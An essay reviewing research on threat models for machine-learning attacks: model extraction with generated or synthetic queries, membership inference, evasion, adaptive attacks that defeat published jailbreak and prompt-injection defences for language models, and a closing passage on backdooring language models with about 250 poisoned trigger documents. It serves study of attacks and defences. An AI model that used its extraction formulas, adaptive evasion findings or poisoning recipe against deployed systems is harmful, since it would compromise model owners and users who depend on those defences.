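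PET is not a hard enough test to support this conclusion. The frames are new, but any general-purpose image generator can draw a cat, a dog or a bird. A harder test would use a class that is rare or absent in the generator's training data, such as a defect in one manufacturer's components. The paper also gives no accuracy for the PET target, and it omits the baseline's results because the dataset was too small for the baseline to work well. Frames from the same video tend to look alike, so the test may have been easy if frames from one clip were in both the training and the test set. Ye and colleagues don't describe how they split the frames.

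Results from Shipard and colleagues suggest that generative models are more useful when the subject is familiar. Their method reached 81 per cent accuracy on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, but only 42.5 per cent on the satellite images of EuroSAT, even with the most varied prompts. They did not query a target model, and doing so might have improved the results. EuroSAT may also be harder for other reasons. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that results for household pets apply to specialised images.

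Some evidence also counts against the premise that a generator's training data covers the target's. The developers of Stable Diffusion filtered out training images that were small, unattractive or possibly pornographic. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) reports that at most 3 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10 and five other standard datasets would pass all the filters. The filtering makes it less likely that the generator had memorised CIFAR-10, which makes the attack more credible. But it also means that the generator learned what a frog looks like from larger and better photographs than the target did. The attack on CIFAR-10 still largely succeeded, so a generator can be useful without matching the target's data distribution, provided that it has learned the classes.

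### The missing comparison with earlier data-free attacks

Ye and colleagues say that earlier data-free attacks either needed white-box access or performed worse, and they cite MAZE, an extraction attack from 2021, as an example of lower performance. They did not test MAZE or any other established data-free attack. The only data-free methods in their experiments are random pixels and random words, which they devised themselves.

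Stronger competing methods already existed. *Exploring and Exploiting Data-Free Model Stealing*, published in 2023, describes earlier attacks that replaced real data with synthetic queries but needed the target to return class probabilities. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, from 2022, addressed targets that return only a label. It also noted that an attacker could use the resulting copy for membership inference, inversion or evasion, so reusing one extracted model for several attacks was not new either.

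The experiments show that a pretrained generator works far better than random inputs and, for extraction, often nearly as well as the training data. They don't include earlier data-free attacks as baselines, so they don't show how much an attacker gains by using a pretrained generator instead.

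## The case that generated inputs continue an older line of attacks

In 2016, years before text-to-image models could produce a picture of a lesion, researchers began describing attackers who make their own inputs. On this view, prompting a generator improves on something attackers could already do, and the threat differs only in degree. But some of the older methods needed a few real examples, others needed millions of queries, and one, its inventors warned, might fail on detailed images.

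### Enlarging a small set of real images

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues wanted to evade classifiers that return only hard labels. Their attacker doesn't know the target's parameters or architecture and has no large training set. They first tried training surrogates on random noise labelled by the target, but the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise is unlike the inputs the target normally receives. They therefore gave the attacker a small seed set of real images and a way to enlarge it.

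The attacker submits the seed images to the target f and trains a first surrogate f̂ on the answers. For each image x, the attacker then computes how the surrogate's score for the label f(x) responds to a small change in each pixel. These responses form one row of the surrogate's Jacobian, the table of how every output depends on every input. The attacker moves each pixel by a small step λ in the direction that raises the score, and adds the new image to the set:

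Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ { x + λ · sgn(J(x)[f(x)]) : x ∈ Sₜ }

Here Sₜ is the set after t rounds, J(x)[f(x)] is the row of the Jacobian for the target's label, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. The attacker gets labels for the new images from the target, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The new images lie in the directions in which the output changes fastest, where a surrogate needs the most examples. The set doubles each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds.

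Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got access to a classifier that was 94.97 per cent accurate and whose workings they could not see. Starting from 150 other MNIST images, they trained a surrogate that was 81.2 per cent accurate, and the service misclassified 84.24 per cent of the digits they altered using it. They then replaced the 150 images with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The new surrogate was only 67 per cent accurate, yet the service still misclassified 78.72 per cent of the digits altered using it. Models they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services misclassified 96.19 and 88.94 per cent of altered digits after only 800 queries. In these tests, the attack could change a pixel by up to 30 per cent of its range, which is a lot, although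 the researchers judged that people could still read the digits.

The trackpad experiment comes closest to today's use of generated images, because the attacker made the seeds instead of collecting them. An image generator might extend the method to subjects that few people could draw convincingly, such as a melanoma.

The attack also had limits. Surrogates reached 84 to 89 per cent fidelity for four types of target, but at most 63 per cent for decision trees, which classify inputs through a sequence of simple tests. Training the target on altered images also helped protect it if the alterations were large enough. When the training alterations were as large as the attacker's, only 1.31 per cent of the attacker's images worked, compared with 38.54 per cent when they were half that size.

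A few months later, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reported that altered inputs often fool other models trained for the same task, even if the architectures or training sets differ. According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers later used the seed-set attack to test their defences. Evasion attacks soon no longer needed a surrogate model. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) estimated gradients directly from the target's outputs and succeeded about as often as white-box attackers on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

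The method copied models less accurately in later tests. In *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020), its surrogates reached only 0.13 to 0.69 times the target's accuracy. The lowest figure came from a dataset of German traffic signs on which Papernot and colleagues had reached 71.42 per cent accuracy from 1,000 seeds, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

### Searching for records that the target recognises

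Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced shadow models and so had to explain where an attacker would get the data to train them. One of their answers requires no data. They reasoned that records which the target assigns to a class with high confidence should resemble its training records for that class, so the attacker can search for such records by trial and error. For a class c, the search (a form of hill-climbing) works as follows:

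1. Fill in a record at random and submit it to the target.
2. If its score for class c is at least as high as the best so far, make it the current best record. Otherwise discard it.
3. If the new best record's score exceeds a threshold and c is its highest-scoring class, add it to the dataset with a probability equal to the score, and stop.
4. Otherwise change k randomly chosen features of the best record, submit the result and return to step 2. After several rejections in a row, halve k to narrow the search.

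Shokri and colleagues tried this on a classifier that Google's service had trained on the purchases of 10,000 shoppers. Each record had 600 yes-or-no features, one per product, and the classifier sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. The search took 156 queries per record on average, which implies about 4.7 million queries for the 30,000 records they generated. They also tested a method that needs fewer queries, in which the attacker knows what share of shoppers buys each product and draws every feature independently from these shares.

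The table compares the resulting attacks. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really are members, and recall is the true-positive rate. The last column gives false-positive rates, which the paper does not report but which can be calculated from precision and recall because the test sets contained equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Data for the shadow models | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
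|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 7 per cent |
| Records found by searching | 0.896 | 0.526 | 6 per cent |
| Records drawn from purchase shares | 0.795 | 0.991 | 26 per cent |

With the records found by searching, the attack had about the same precision as with real ones but found only half as many members. The paper's introduction gives the accuracy of the attack using fully synthetic data as 90 per cent, but this appears to be its precision. The precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 73 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for real records.

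Precision fell below 0.1 for a few classes, each of which made up less than 0.6 per cent of the training data. Some had fewer than 30 records. The target model was trained on too few examples of these shoppers to classify them confidently, so its confidence scores gave the search little guidance. In a medical service, the equivalent class would be a rare diagnosis.

Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail when the inputs are high-resolution images and the task is complex. A photograph has far more features than a shopping record, and random changes to its pixels are unlikely to produce anything like a lesion. The search also relies on confidence scores, since a hard label doesn't show whether a change has brought the record closer to the class.

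LiRA, the stronger attack from 2021, still assumes that the attacker can draw samples from the training distribution. A text-to-image model can supply detailed pictures without any search, so for shadow models of image classifiers it does more than make an existing method easier. It is less clear how much an attacker gains, because Ye and colleagues' main results for membership inference were weak.

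### Training a generator against the target

Researchers borrowed a technique from knowledge distillation to extract models without seeds or random search. In knowledge distillation, a model's owner trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, usually to save computing power. When the original training data is unavailable, the owner can train a generator to produce the inputs. This required white-box access to the large model until 2020, when Kariyappa and colleagues adapted it to the black-box setting with MAZE, and Truong, Walls and colleagues did so with DFME, in *Data-Free Model Extraction*. Both methods assume that the target returns confidence vectors.

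The generator in these attacks is a small network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. Unlike a text-to-image model, it starts with random parameters and no knowledge of real photographs. Let L(x) measure how strongly surrogate and target disagree about an image x. The attacker trains the surrogate f̂ to reduce the disagreement on the generator's images and the generator G to increase it:

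min over f̂, max over G: E_z [ L(G(z)) ]

E_z is the average over random inputs z. As the surrogate learns to match the target on one kind of image, the generator shifts to producing other kinds on which the two still differ.

To train the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of L, which shows how the disagreement changes with each pixel. This depends on the target's hidden parameters, so the attacker has to estimate it from queries. DFME uses the estimator

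∇L(x) ≈ (1/m) · Σᵢ d · [ (L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)) / ε ] · uᵢ

Here d is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), each of the m vectors uᵢ is a random direction of length one, and ε is a small step, 0.001 in the experiments. The fraction is the slope of the disagreement along uᵢ. A random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient, and the factor d corrects for this. The attacker can then backpropagate the estimate through the generator, whose parameters are known. Estimating the gradient for those millions of parameters directly would take far more queries.

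This is a kind of finite-difference method that uses random directions. The textbook version changes one input value at a time and would need 3,073 queries for a single CIFAR-10 image, which Truong and colleagues considered too many. Random directions need only m + 1 queries, where m is the number of directions, and in their main experiments m was 1. The estimate is then almost at right angles to the true gradient, but it still points towards greater disagreement, which was enough for the attack to work. When they reversed the estimate's direction at random half of the time, the surrogate's accuracy never exceeded 20 per cent. The attack took about 10 million queries to reach 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction per image, and 20 million with ten.

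The measure of disagreement also made a large difference. MAZE uses the KL divergence between the two confidence vectors, whose gradients shrink as the surrogate approaches the target, leaving the generator with less guidance. DFME adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. The attacker can't see the target's logits, but the logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant shared by all classes. In the models Truong and colleagues examined, the logits averaged almost exactly zero, so the attacker can recover them by subtracting the mean of the logarithms from each one. On CIFAR-10, DFME's surrogate reached 88.1 per cent accuracy with this measure and 76.7 per cent with the KL divergence.

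The surrogate needed 20 million queries to reach 88.1 per cent accuracy, compared with the target's 95.5 per cent. Thirty million queries raised its accuracy to 89.9 per cent. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the surrogate reached 95.2 per cent after 2 million queries, one percentage point below its target. However, SVHN is an easy task, and a surrogate trained on random inputs reached 84 per cent. These query counts exclude those an attacker would use to tune the method, and the results seemed to be sensitive to tuning.

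Kariyappa and colleagues report that MAZE reached 0.91 to 0.99 times the target's accuracy on four image datasets. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce this: their own version of MAZE reached 45.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 0.48 times the target's. They say that Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share the original code. Truong and colleagues' version may be at fault, but the failure to reproduce MAZE's results makes DFME's figures the safer guide to what such attacks achieved.

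Both groups found that real data still helps. When Truong and colleagues queried the CIFAR-10 target with images from CIFAR-100, a related collection drawn from the same source, the surrogate reached 93.5 per cent, better than DFME at any budget they report. With house numbers it reached at most 66.6 per cent, and with MNIST digits 37.2 per cent. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE a small number of the target's training examples (100, for instance), it needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries. Truong and colleagues suggested training a rough surrogate on whatever data is available and then refining it with DFME. Generated photographs could be used for the first stage, although neither group tested this.

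### Hard labels and smaller budgets

DFME's gradient estimate fails if the target returns only a label. A step of 0.001 almost never changes the label, so the slope contains no information about the target. *CaBaGe* (2024), a later extraction attack, notes this weakness and DFME's large number of queries, and describes methods that followed. One of them, DisGUIDE, trains more than one surrogate and has the generator look for inputs on which the surrogates disagree. The attacker can calculate this disagreement without querying the target. Another, IDEAL, submits the inputs about which the surrogate is most confident.

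In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue that inputs the surrogate already classifies confidently waste queries, because the target usually gives the same label and the surrogate learns little. They instead train the generator to produce images near the surrogate's decision boundary by minimising the variance of the surrogate's scores, which is lowest when all classes are rated equally likely. On its own, this would produce images only at the point where all classes meet, so a further term rewards differences between images of the same class and spreads them along the boundary. When the surrogate and target agree on an image's label, the attacker also trains on flipped or rotated copies, which usually keep that label and need no further queries.

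Pei and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| DFME | 250,000 | 12.35 |
| IDEAL | 50,000 | 33.88 |
| DFTA | 50,000 | 39.45 |
| Pei and colleagues' method | 30,000 | 43.86 |

DFME did little better than guessing here, although it reached 88.1 per cent when it had confidence vectors and 80 times as many queries. The new method is the best of the four, but its surrogate gets more than half of the images wrong. It did much better on MNIST, reaching 80.24 per cent after 5,000 queries. Against an MNIST classifier on Microsoft's Azure service, it needed 20,000 queries to match the accuracy DFTA reached with 100,000.

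Pei and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, about three quarters of the altered images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target. This is limited evidence that the surrogate was a good copy, because DaST, an older method whose surrogate was only 11.92 per cent accurate, still fooled the target with 43 to 59 per cent of its images. The permitted alterations were large, up to 32 steps on a pixel's 255-step scale, and may have confused the target regardless of what the surrogate had learned.

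Pei and colleagues concede that their method and existing ones "generate samples that lack any semantic information". The images show where the target's decision boundaries lie, but they don't depict anything. This is the clearest technical difference from prompted images, and it probably affects the number of queries needed. Ye and colleagues' surrogate reached 0.93 times its target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with at least 60,000 queries, and DFME's reached 0.92 times with 20 million. If Ye and colleagues used close to that minimum, recognisable images reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 300. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different targets.

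### When someone else collected the data

The continuity argument also has a conceptual part, about where a generator's information comes from. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes generative models as a way to sample new data from a distribution learned from existing data. An image generator can therefore produce a picture of a melanoma only because its developers collected pictures and captions that show what one looks like. The attacker adds a prompt, usually little more than the class name. DFME's generator has no such training data, so any information its images contain about the task comes from the target model's outputs.

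By this reasoning, an attacker with a pretrained generator has access to data, although in an unusual form. If the attacker downloaded ImageNet to use for queries, nobody would call the attack data-free just because other people had taken the photographs. Shipard and colleagues trained a classifier on generated images alone, which supports this view. Oliynyk and colleagues likewise count the use of pretrained models as part of what the attacker knows.

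Whether such an attack counts as "data-free" depends on the definition. *MEGEX* (2021), which presents an extraction attack on models that explain their predictions, defines a data-free attack as one that does not require the attacker to collect input data. Prompting a generator clearly qualifies. Oliynyk and colleagues instead require that no real data be used to obtain the surrogate. If this requirement covers only the images used to train the surrogate, prompting a generator still qualifies, but it does not if the requirement also covers the photographs used to train the generator.

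Kariyappa and colleagues' threat model for MAZE is even stricter. Their data-free attacker has neither the target's training data nor "a good way to sample from the target data distribution". A generator that draws realistic lesions is such a way, so the better the generator works, the weaker the case for calling the attack data-free under this definition. The condition is hard to apply because someone has to decide what counts as a good way to sample, but it reflects what the attacker can do more closely than a definition based on who took the photographs.

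How researchers define "data-free" affects which attacks they compare. DFME's attacker needs to know the format of the inputs and outputs and roughly what kind of network suits the task. Ye and colleagues' attacker also has to know what each class means and find a generator that can depict it. If researchers ranked both attacks as "data-free", the prompting method's efficiency would seem to come from the method alone, when it comes partly from the data the generator's developers used.

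### A generator that anyone can use

Defenders of the new-threat view can accept all this and reply that a threat model describes a particular attacker, not the total amount of information in the world. Truong and colleagues point out that gathering a suitable dataset can take a lot of time and money, and is often hardest for the most valuable models. A generator's developers have already spent that time and money. If they offer the generator as a public service, an attacker who could never have assembled the data can use it for the price of an account, even though the information in it is not new.

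How strong this reply is depends on what other data the attacker could have used. Anyone can already download the 10,000 lesion images on which Ye and colleagues tested their attack, so a generator hardly increases the number of people who could attack a melanoma classifier. At the other extreme, a generator has probably had little chance to learn subjects such as defects in one company's components. The reply is strongest between these extremes, for subjects that people often photograph but nobody has collected into a public dataset. Cracked windscreens, which an insurer could use a classifier to detect, might be an example.

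People without data could also have used data-free model extraction (DFME), at least against targets that return confidence vectors, so the generator mainly helps attackers who could not make millions of queries. At ten queries per second, the 20 million queries for DFME take 23 days, and the 60,000 for an attack with a generator take less than two hours. If an insurer limited each customer to a few thousand images a day, DFME would take years, but the attack with a generator would take only a few weeks.

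## The case for modelling likely attackers and the case for assuming the strongest

A daily limit on images protects an insurer only against attackers who can't get around it. An attacker might open several accounts, and an employee might already have a copy of the model. Some researchers want threat models to describe likely attackers, so that companies spend money on threats they will meet. Others want them to describe the strongest attacker a system could face, because a defence that stops only weak attackers may fail as soon as someone studies it.

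The choice also affects how much a generator matters. A generator hardly helps outsiders copy a model if they can submit only fifty images, and it adds nothing to the threat model if the company already assumes that its attackers have good data.

### What companies let outsiders do

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the assumptions behind published attacks with how companies use their models. Between April and July 2023 they surveyed 271 practitioners, asking each about a single project. They found that all six types of attack they considered, including extraction, evasion, poisoning and membership inference, were possible in practice. But they concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more advantages than they do in practice.

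The most common arrangement, which 32.8 per cent of respondents reported, lets outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but gives them neither the training data nor the parameters. Another 25.1 per cent gave outsiders no access, and 7.4 per cent let them submit inputs but not see the outputs. A separate 25.1 per cent left at least one of the relevant questions unanswered. Among the 203 people who answered them all, about 44 per cent reported the most common arrangement and a third gave outsiders no access.

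White-box evasion was possible against the models of only 4.1 per cent of respondents, and black-box evasion against those of 34.6 per cent.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make over the model's lifetime. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that published attacks needed, which Grosse and colleagues took from two earlier reviews.

| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners (per cent) | Black-box evasion papers | Extraction papers |
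|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8 | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4 | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1 | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6 | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1 | – | – |

Most companies allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most attacks need a moderate number. An attack that needs 500 queries also works where there is no limit, so this mismatch is less damaging to the research than it looks. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 29 and 44 per cent of the models in their sample.

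These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many more models a generator exposes to extraction. An attacker could send DFME's 20 million queries to the 15.6 per cent of models without a limit, and perhaps to some of the 1.1 per cent that allow more than 100,000. Ye and colleagues' attack with generated images needs about 60,000 queries, which between 16.7 and 24.1 per cent of models would allow. Reducing the number of queries by a factor of 300 therefore adds at most 8.5 percentage points. The comparison ignores the attacker's costs and the differences between tasks, but it suggests that for most of these models the owner's access policy matters more than the efficiency of the attack.

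For poisoning, Grosse and colleagues relied on a review of 16 papers, 13 of which studied attacks that altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. The other three studied attacks that altered more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 fell in the same range. The researchers had no direct measure of how much data an attacker could alter in practice, so they asked survey respondents what share of their training data came from public sources such as the internet. About 30 per cent of respondents used no public data, and 20.4 per cent used some but less than a tenth. The researchers estimate that fewer than 10.7 per cent were in the range that most papers study. The true share may be higher, because the printed questionnaire has no answer between 15 and 25 per cent.

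Few companies (6.6 per cent) give outsiders direct access to their training data, but almost half of the respondents fine-tuned models from third parties. Someone who tampers with such a model can plant a backdoor without touching the company's own data.

The survey has other limits besides the missing answers. It covers only the channels that practitioners knew about and reported, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be larger. They recruited largely through personal contacts and social media, and most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Their margin of error of about 6 per cent doesn't account for any bias from this sampling. Only 51.7 per cent of respondents had models in production, so some of those who allowed no queries may not have released anything yet. The researchers also dropped a question about confidence scores after pretests,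 so the survey didn't measure how many companies return the detailed outputs that DFME needs.

Grosse and colleagues grouped a company's clients with its employees and counted only third parties as outsiders. The lesion company, whose service is open to any registered clinic, might therefore have answered that outsiders had no access, even though a rival firm could attack the service by registering as a clinic.

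### What attackers have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues use three case studies to argue that even attackers with enough access may have easier methods than those in the literature. Their group included employees of Meta and the security company Norton as well as academics.

The first case is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, for instance with an image classifier. Spammers whose posts disappear usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get a different response another time. The first layer also stops anyone who sends many queries in a short time, which would make it hard to collect labels for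 a surrogate model. Most papers on evading spam filters instead assume a single classifier that the attacker can query at will.

For the second case, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples, inputs altered to mislead a model, among the pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector. The detector uses image classifiers to recognise fake copies of well-known websites. In July 2022 it passed 9,174 pages to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers stopped after about half of these pages, when they had found 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The phishers had used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped part of the image on 20. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that gradient calculations produced any of these changes, but concede that they can't prove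 it.

Another weakness is that the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely. If sophisticated attacks work better than blurred logos, they were less likely to appear in the sample. The case therefore shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but not that sophisticated ones are rare.

The last case, a 2021 competition, shows that the usual measure, the number of queries, is by itself a poor guide to the effort and skill an attack takes. Contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning attack, with 320 queries, came from two professionals who relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and submitted their last entry after 42 days. That figure overstates their labour,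 because they deliberately waited to see how others did. The attack with 608 queries took one person 12 days, and the team with 9,982 queries had automated its work, probably with little human effort.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20 per cent included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27 per cent never mentioned costs. They want every threat model to include costs for both attacker and defender. The defender would judge how likely an attack is by comparing its cost with what the attacker stands to gain, then estimate the damage and decide whether the risk justifies the price of a countermeasure.

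On this approach, a tool that makes an attack cheaper also makes it more likely, provided the cost it removes was holding attackers back. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than computing an adversarial example.

Other researchers complain that the field holds defences to a stricter standard than attacks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on a system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the model's parameters, knows some or all of the hospital's access log, and makes extra requests as cover for the one that matters. When the attacker knew the full log, the cover requests always escaped detection,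 but with partial knowledge they escaped only 25 per cent of the time. Even 30 per cent of a week's log comes to about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Eykholt and colleagues add that a member of the IT staff who had all this information could probably bypass the model entirely.

They also object that researchers judge a defence as if nothing else protected the model. A real company can watch for the unusual queries that usually precede an attack and block the sender. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't query these systems or see their gradients, so the paper argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks impose a heavy burden there for little benefit.

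### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case for assuming the strongest attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a lost key, but if its security depends on a secret design, a single captured machine may ruin that security. Security engineers call reliance on a hidden design "security through obscurity".

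Carlini, Athalye and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They hold that a threat model should assume the attacker fully understands how the defence works, even if the attacker can only query the model. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't learn anything about it from queries. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

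The principle matters more for evasion than for many other properties of a model because robustness concerns the worst case. Suppose that an attacker may change an input x into any x′ within a distance ε. If y is the true label and L measures how wrong the model's prediction is, the model's expected worst-case loss is

R = E[ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

where D is the distance between the inputs and E is the average over ordinary inputs. Nobody can usually calculate the maximum exactly, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. Any particular attack finds some permitted x′, whose loss can't exceed the maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on R. A weak attack makes the defence look better than it is.

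Random testing has the same problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searching for it may find it quickly.

Carlini and colleagues therefore consider tests with existing attacks inadequate. Researchers developed those attacks against earlier defences, and a new defence may stop them by accident. Some defences make the model's gradients useless without making the model more robust. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, while one that trains a surrogate model or estimates the gradient differently still succeeds. Carlini and colleagues want defenders to design an adaptive attack, meaning the attack most likely to defeat the defence being tested. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence,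 since stopping such attackers is "an absolute bare-minimum".

A company that followed this reasoning would not have treated its lack of public training data as a defence. Hospital photographs fail both conditions for a secret, because the company can't replace them with equivalent ones if they leak, and membership inference uses queries to learn something about them. Carlini and colleagues wrote the conditions for secret values inside a defence, so applying them to training data is an inference. They also accept that a threat model may limit the attacker's access to data, as long as the limit is stated.

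### How defences fare against attackers who adapt

The history of evasion research supports the demand for adaptive tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and defeated seven. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen more. The inventors of these thirteen had tried adaptive tests of their own, but the tests were incomplete.

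Recent research on large language models has produced similar results. Many of the defences studied are meant to stop jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. It also describes a study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against each of eight defences against prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that nobody should regard a defence as robust if it has been tested only on a fixed set of attacks.

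At least one developer has accepted the argument for assuming the strongest attacker. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive tests that Google ran on defences for its language model to avoid relying on obscurity.

The success rates show that a good result against old attacks is little evidence of security, but they don't measure how often anyone will attempt an attack. They were also measured on language models, so a defence that monitors queries to a lesion classifier might do better or worse. These studies give no comparable figures for attackers who use generated images.

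Adapting to a defence also requires less than many accounts of the "strongest attacker" suggest. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules. It has no access to the defence's parameters or gradients, and can query the system for at most ten rounds. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) studies defences for language models that look up information in a document collection, and uses an attacker it calls "adaptive but minimal". The defence still did considerably worse than non-adaptive tests had suggested, and the paper says that its most useful finding for practitioners doesn't depend on the attacker having computing power, model access or expertise.

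The phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample fit this description. They adapted to the kind of defence they expected without computing any gradients, blurring and cropping logos to defeat software that reads text in images, a method phishers have used for decades. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients by pointing out that they can instead try random changes and keep the best. Evidence that attackers use simple methods is therefore not evidence that they won't adapt to a new defence.

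### Deciding what to defend and judging the defence

Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the threat model is clear. A company deciding where to spend money needs to know which attacks are likely, but to judge whether a defence works it needs to know how the defence performs against someone trying to break it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should test systems against attackers with perfect knowledge, and object mainly to companies having to pay for such tests when other threats are more common. Carlini and colleagues say that evaluating a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model should differ greatly from evaluating the worst-case performance of a self-driving car's vision system.

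A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Let p be the probability of an attack in a given year, H the harm it would do, e the share of attacks that a defence would stop, and c the yearly cost of the defence. On average, the defence is worth buying if

p · H · e > c

Suppose the lesion company puts the chance of an extraction attack at 2 per cent a year and the harm at £1 million. A defence that costs £10,000 a year and stops 95 per cent of attacks saves an average of £19,000 a year. If attackers adapt and the defence stops only 10 per cent of attacks, it saves £2,000, which is less than it costs. Surveys and case studies help to estimate the chance of an attack (p), while adaptive tests help to estimate the share of attacks the defence stops (e).

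The two sides still disagree about which value of e to use. If the likely attackers never adapt, the 10 per cent figure is too pessimistic and the company may reject a useful defence, but if they do adapt, the 95 per cent figure will hold only for a while. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how an attacker can learn from every failed attempt on a language model while the defence stays the same. An attacker attempting extraction can learn in a similar way, since a blocked account reveals something about what triggers a block. A careful company would therefore use the lower figure for any defence it expects to keep for years, unless it can change the defence faster than attackers learn. It could avoid choosing between the figures only if it had a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attacker, like the one differential privacy offers for membership inference.

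In this calculation, a generator could raise p, because it may bring in people who had a motive and an account but no photographs. It should have little effect on e if the tests already gave the attacker good data. If a company tested its defence only against attackers who lacked data, the test was too weak, and the company should repeat it even if no one has yet attacked the defence with generated images.

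### Counting poisoned documents instead of percentages

Poisoning papers generally describe the attacker's capability as a percentage of the training data, and Grosse and colleagues criticise the percentages as too high. Both sides assume that a percentage is the right measure, but new evidence suggests it may not be for language models.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received roughly 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the larger models received more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally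 otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but attacking it took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

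Earlier work assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. For the smallest model, it is about 7,100 documents. Assuming a fixed percentage therefore implies that attacks become harder as models grow, whereas the experiments suggest that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a larger model and has more text in which to hide them.

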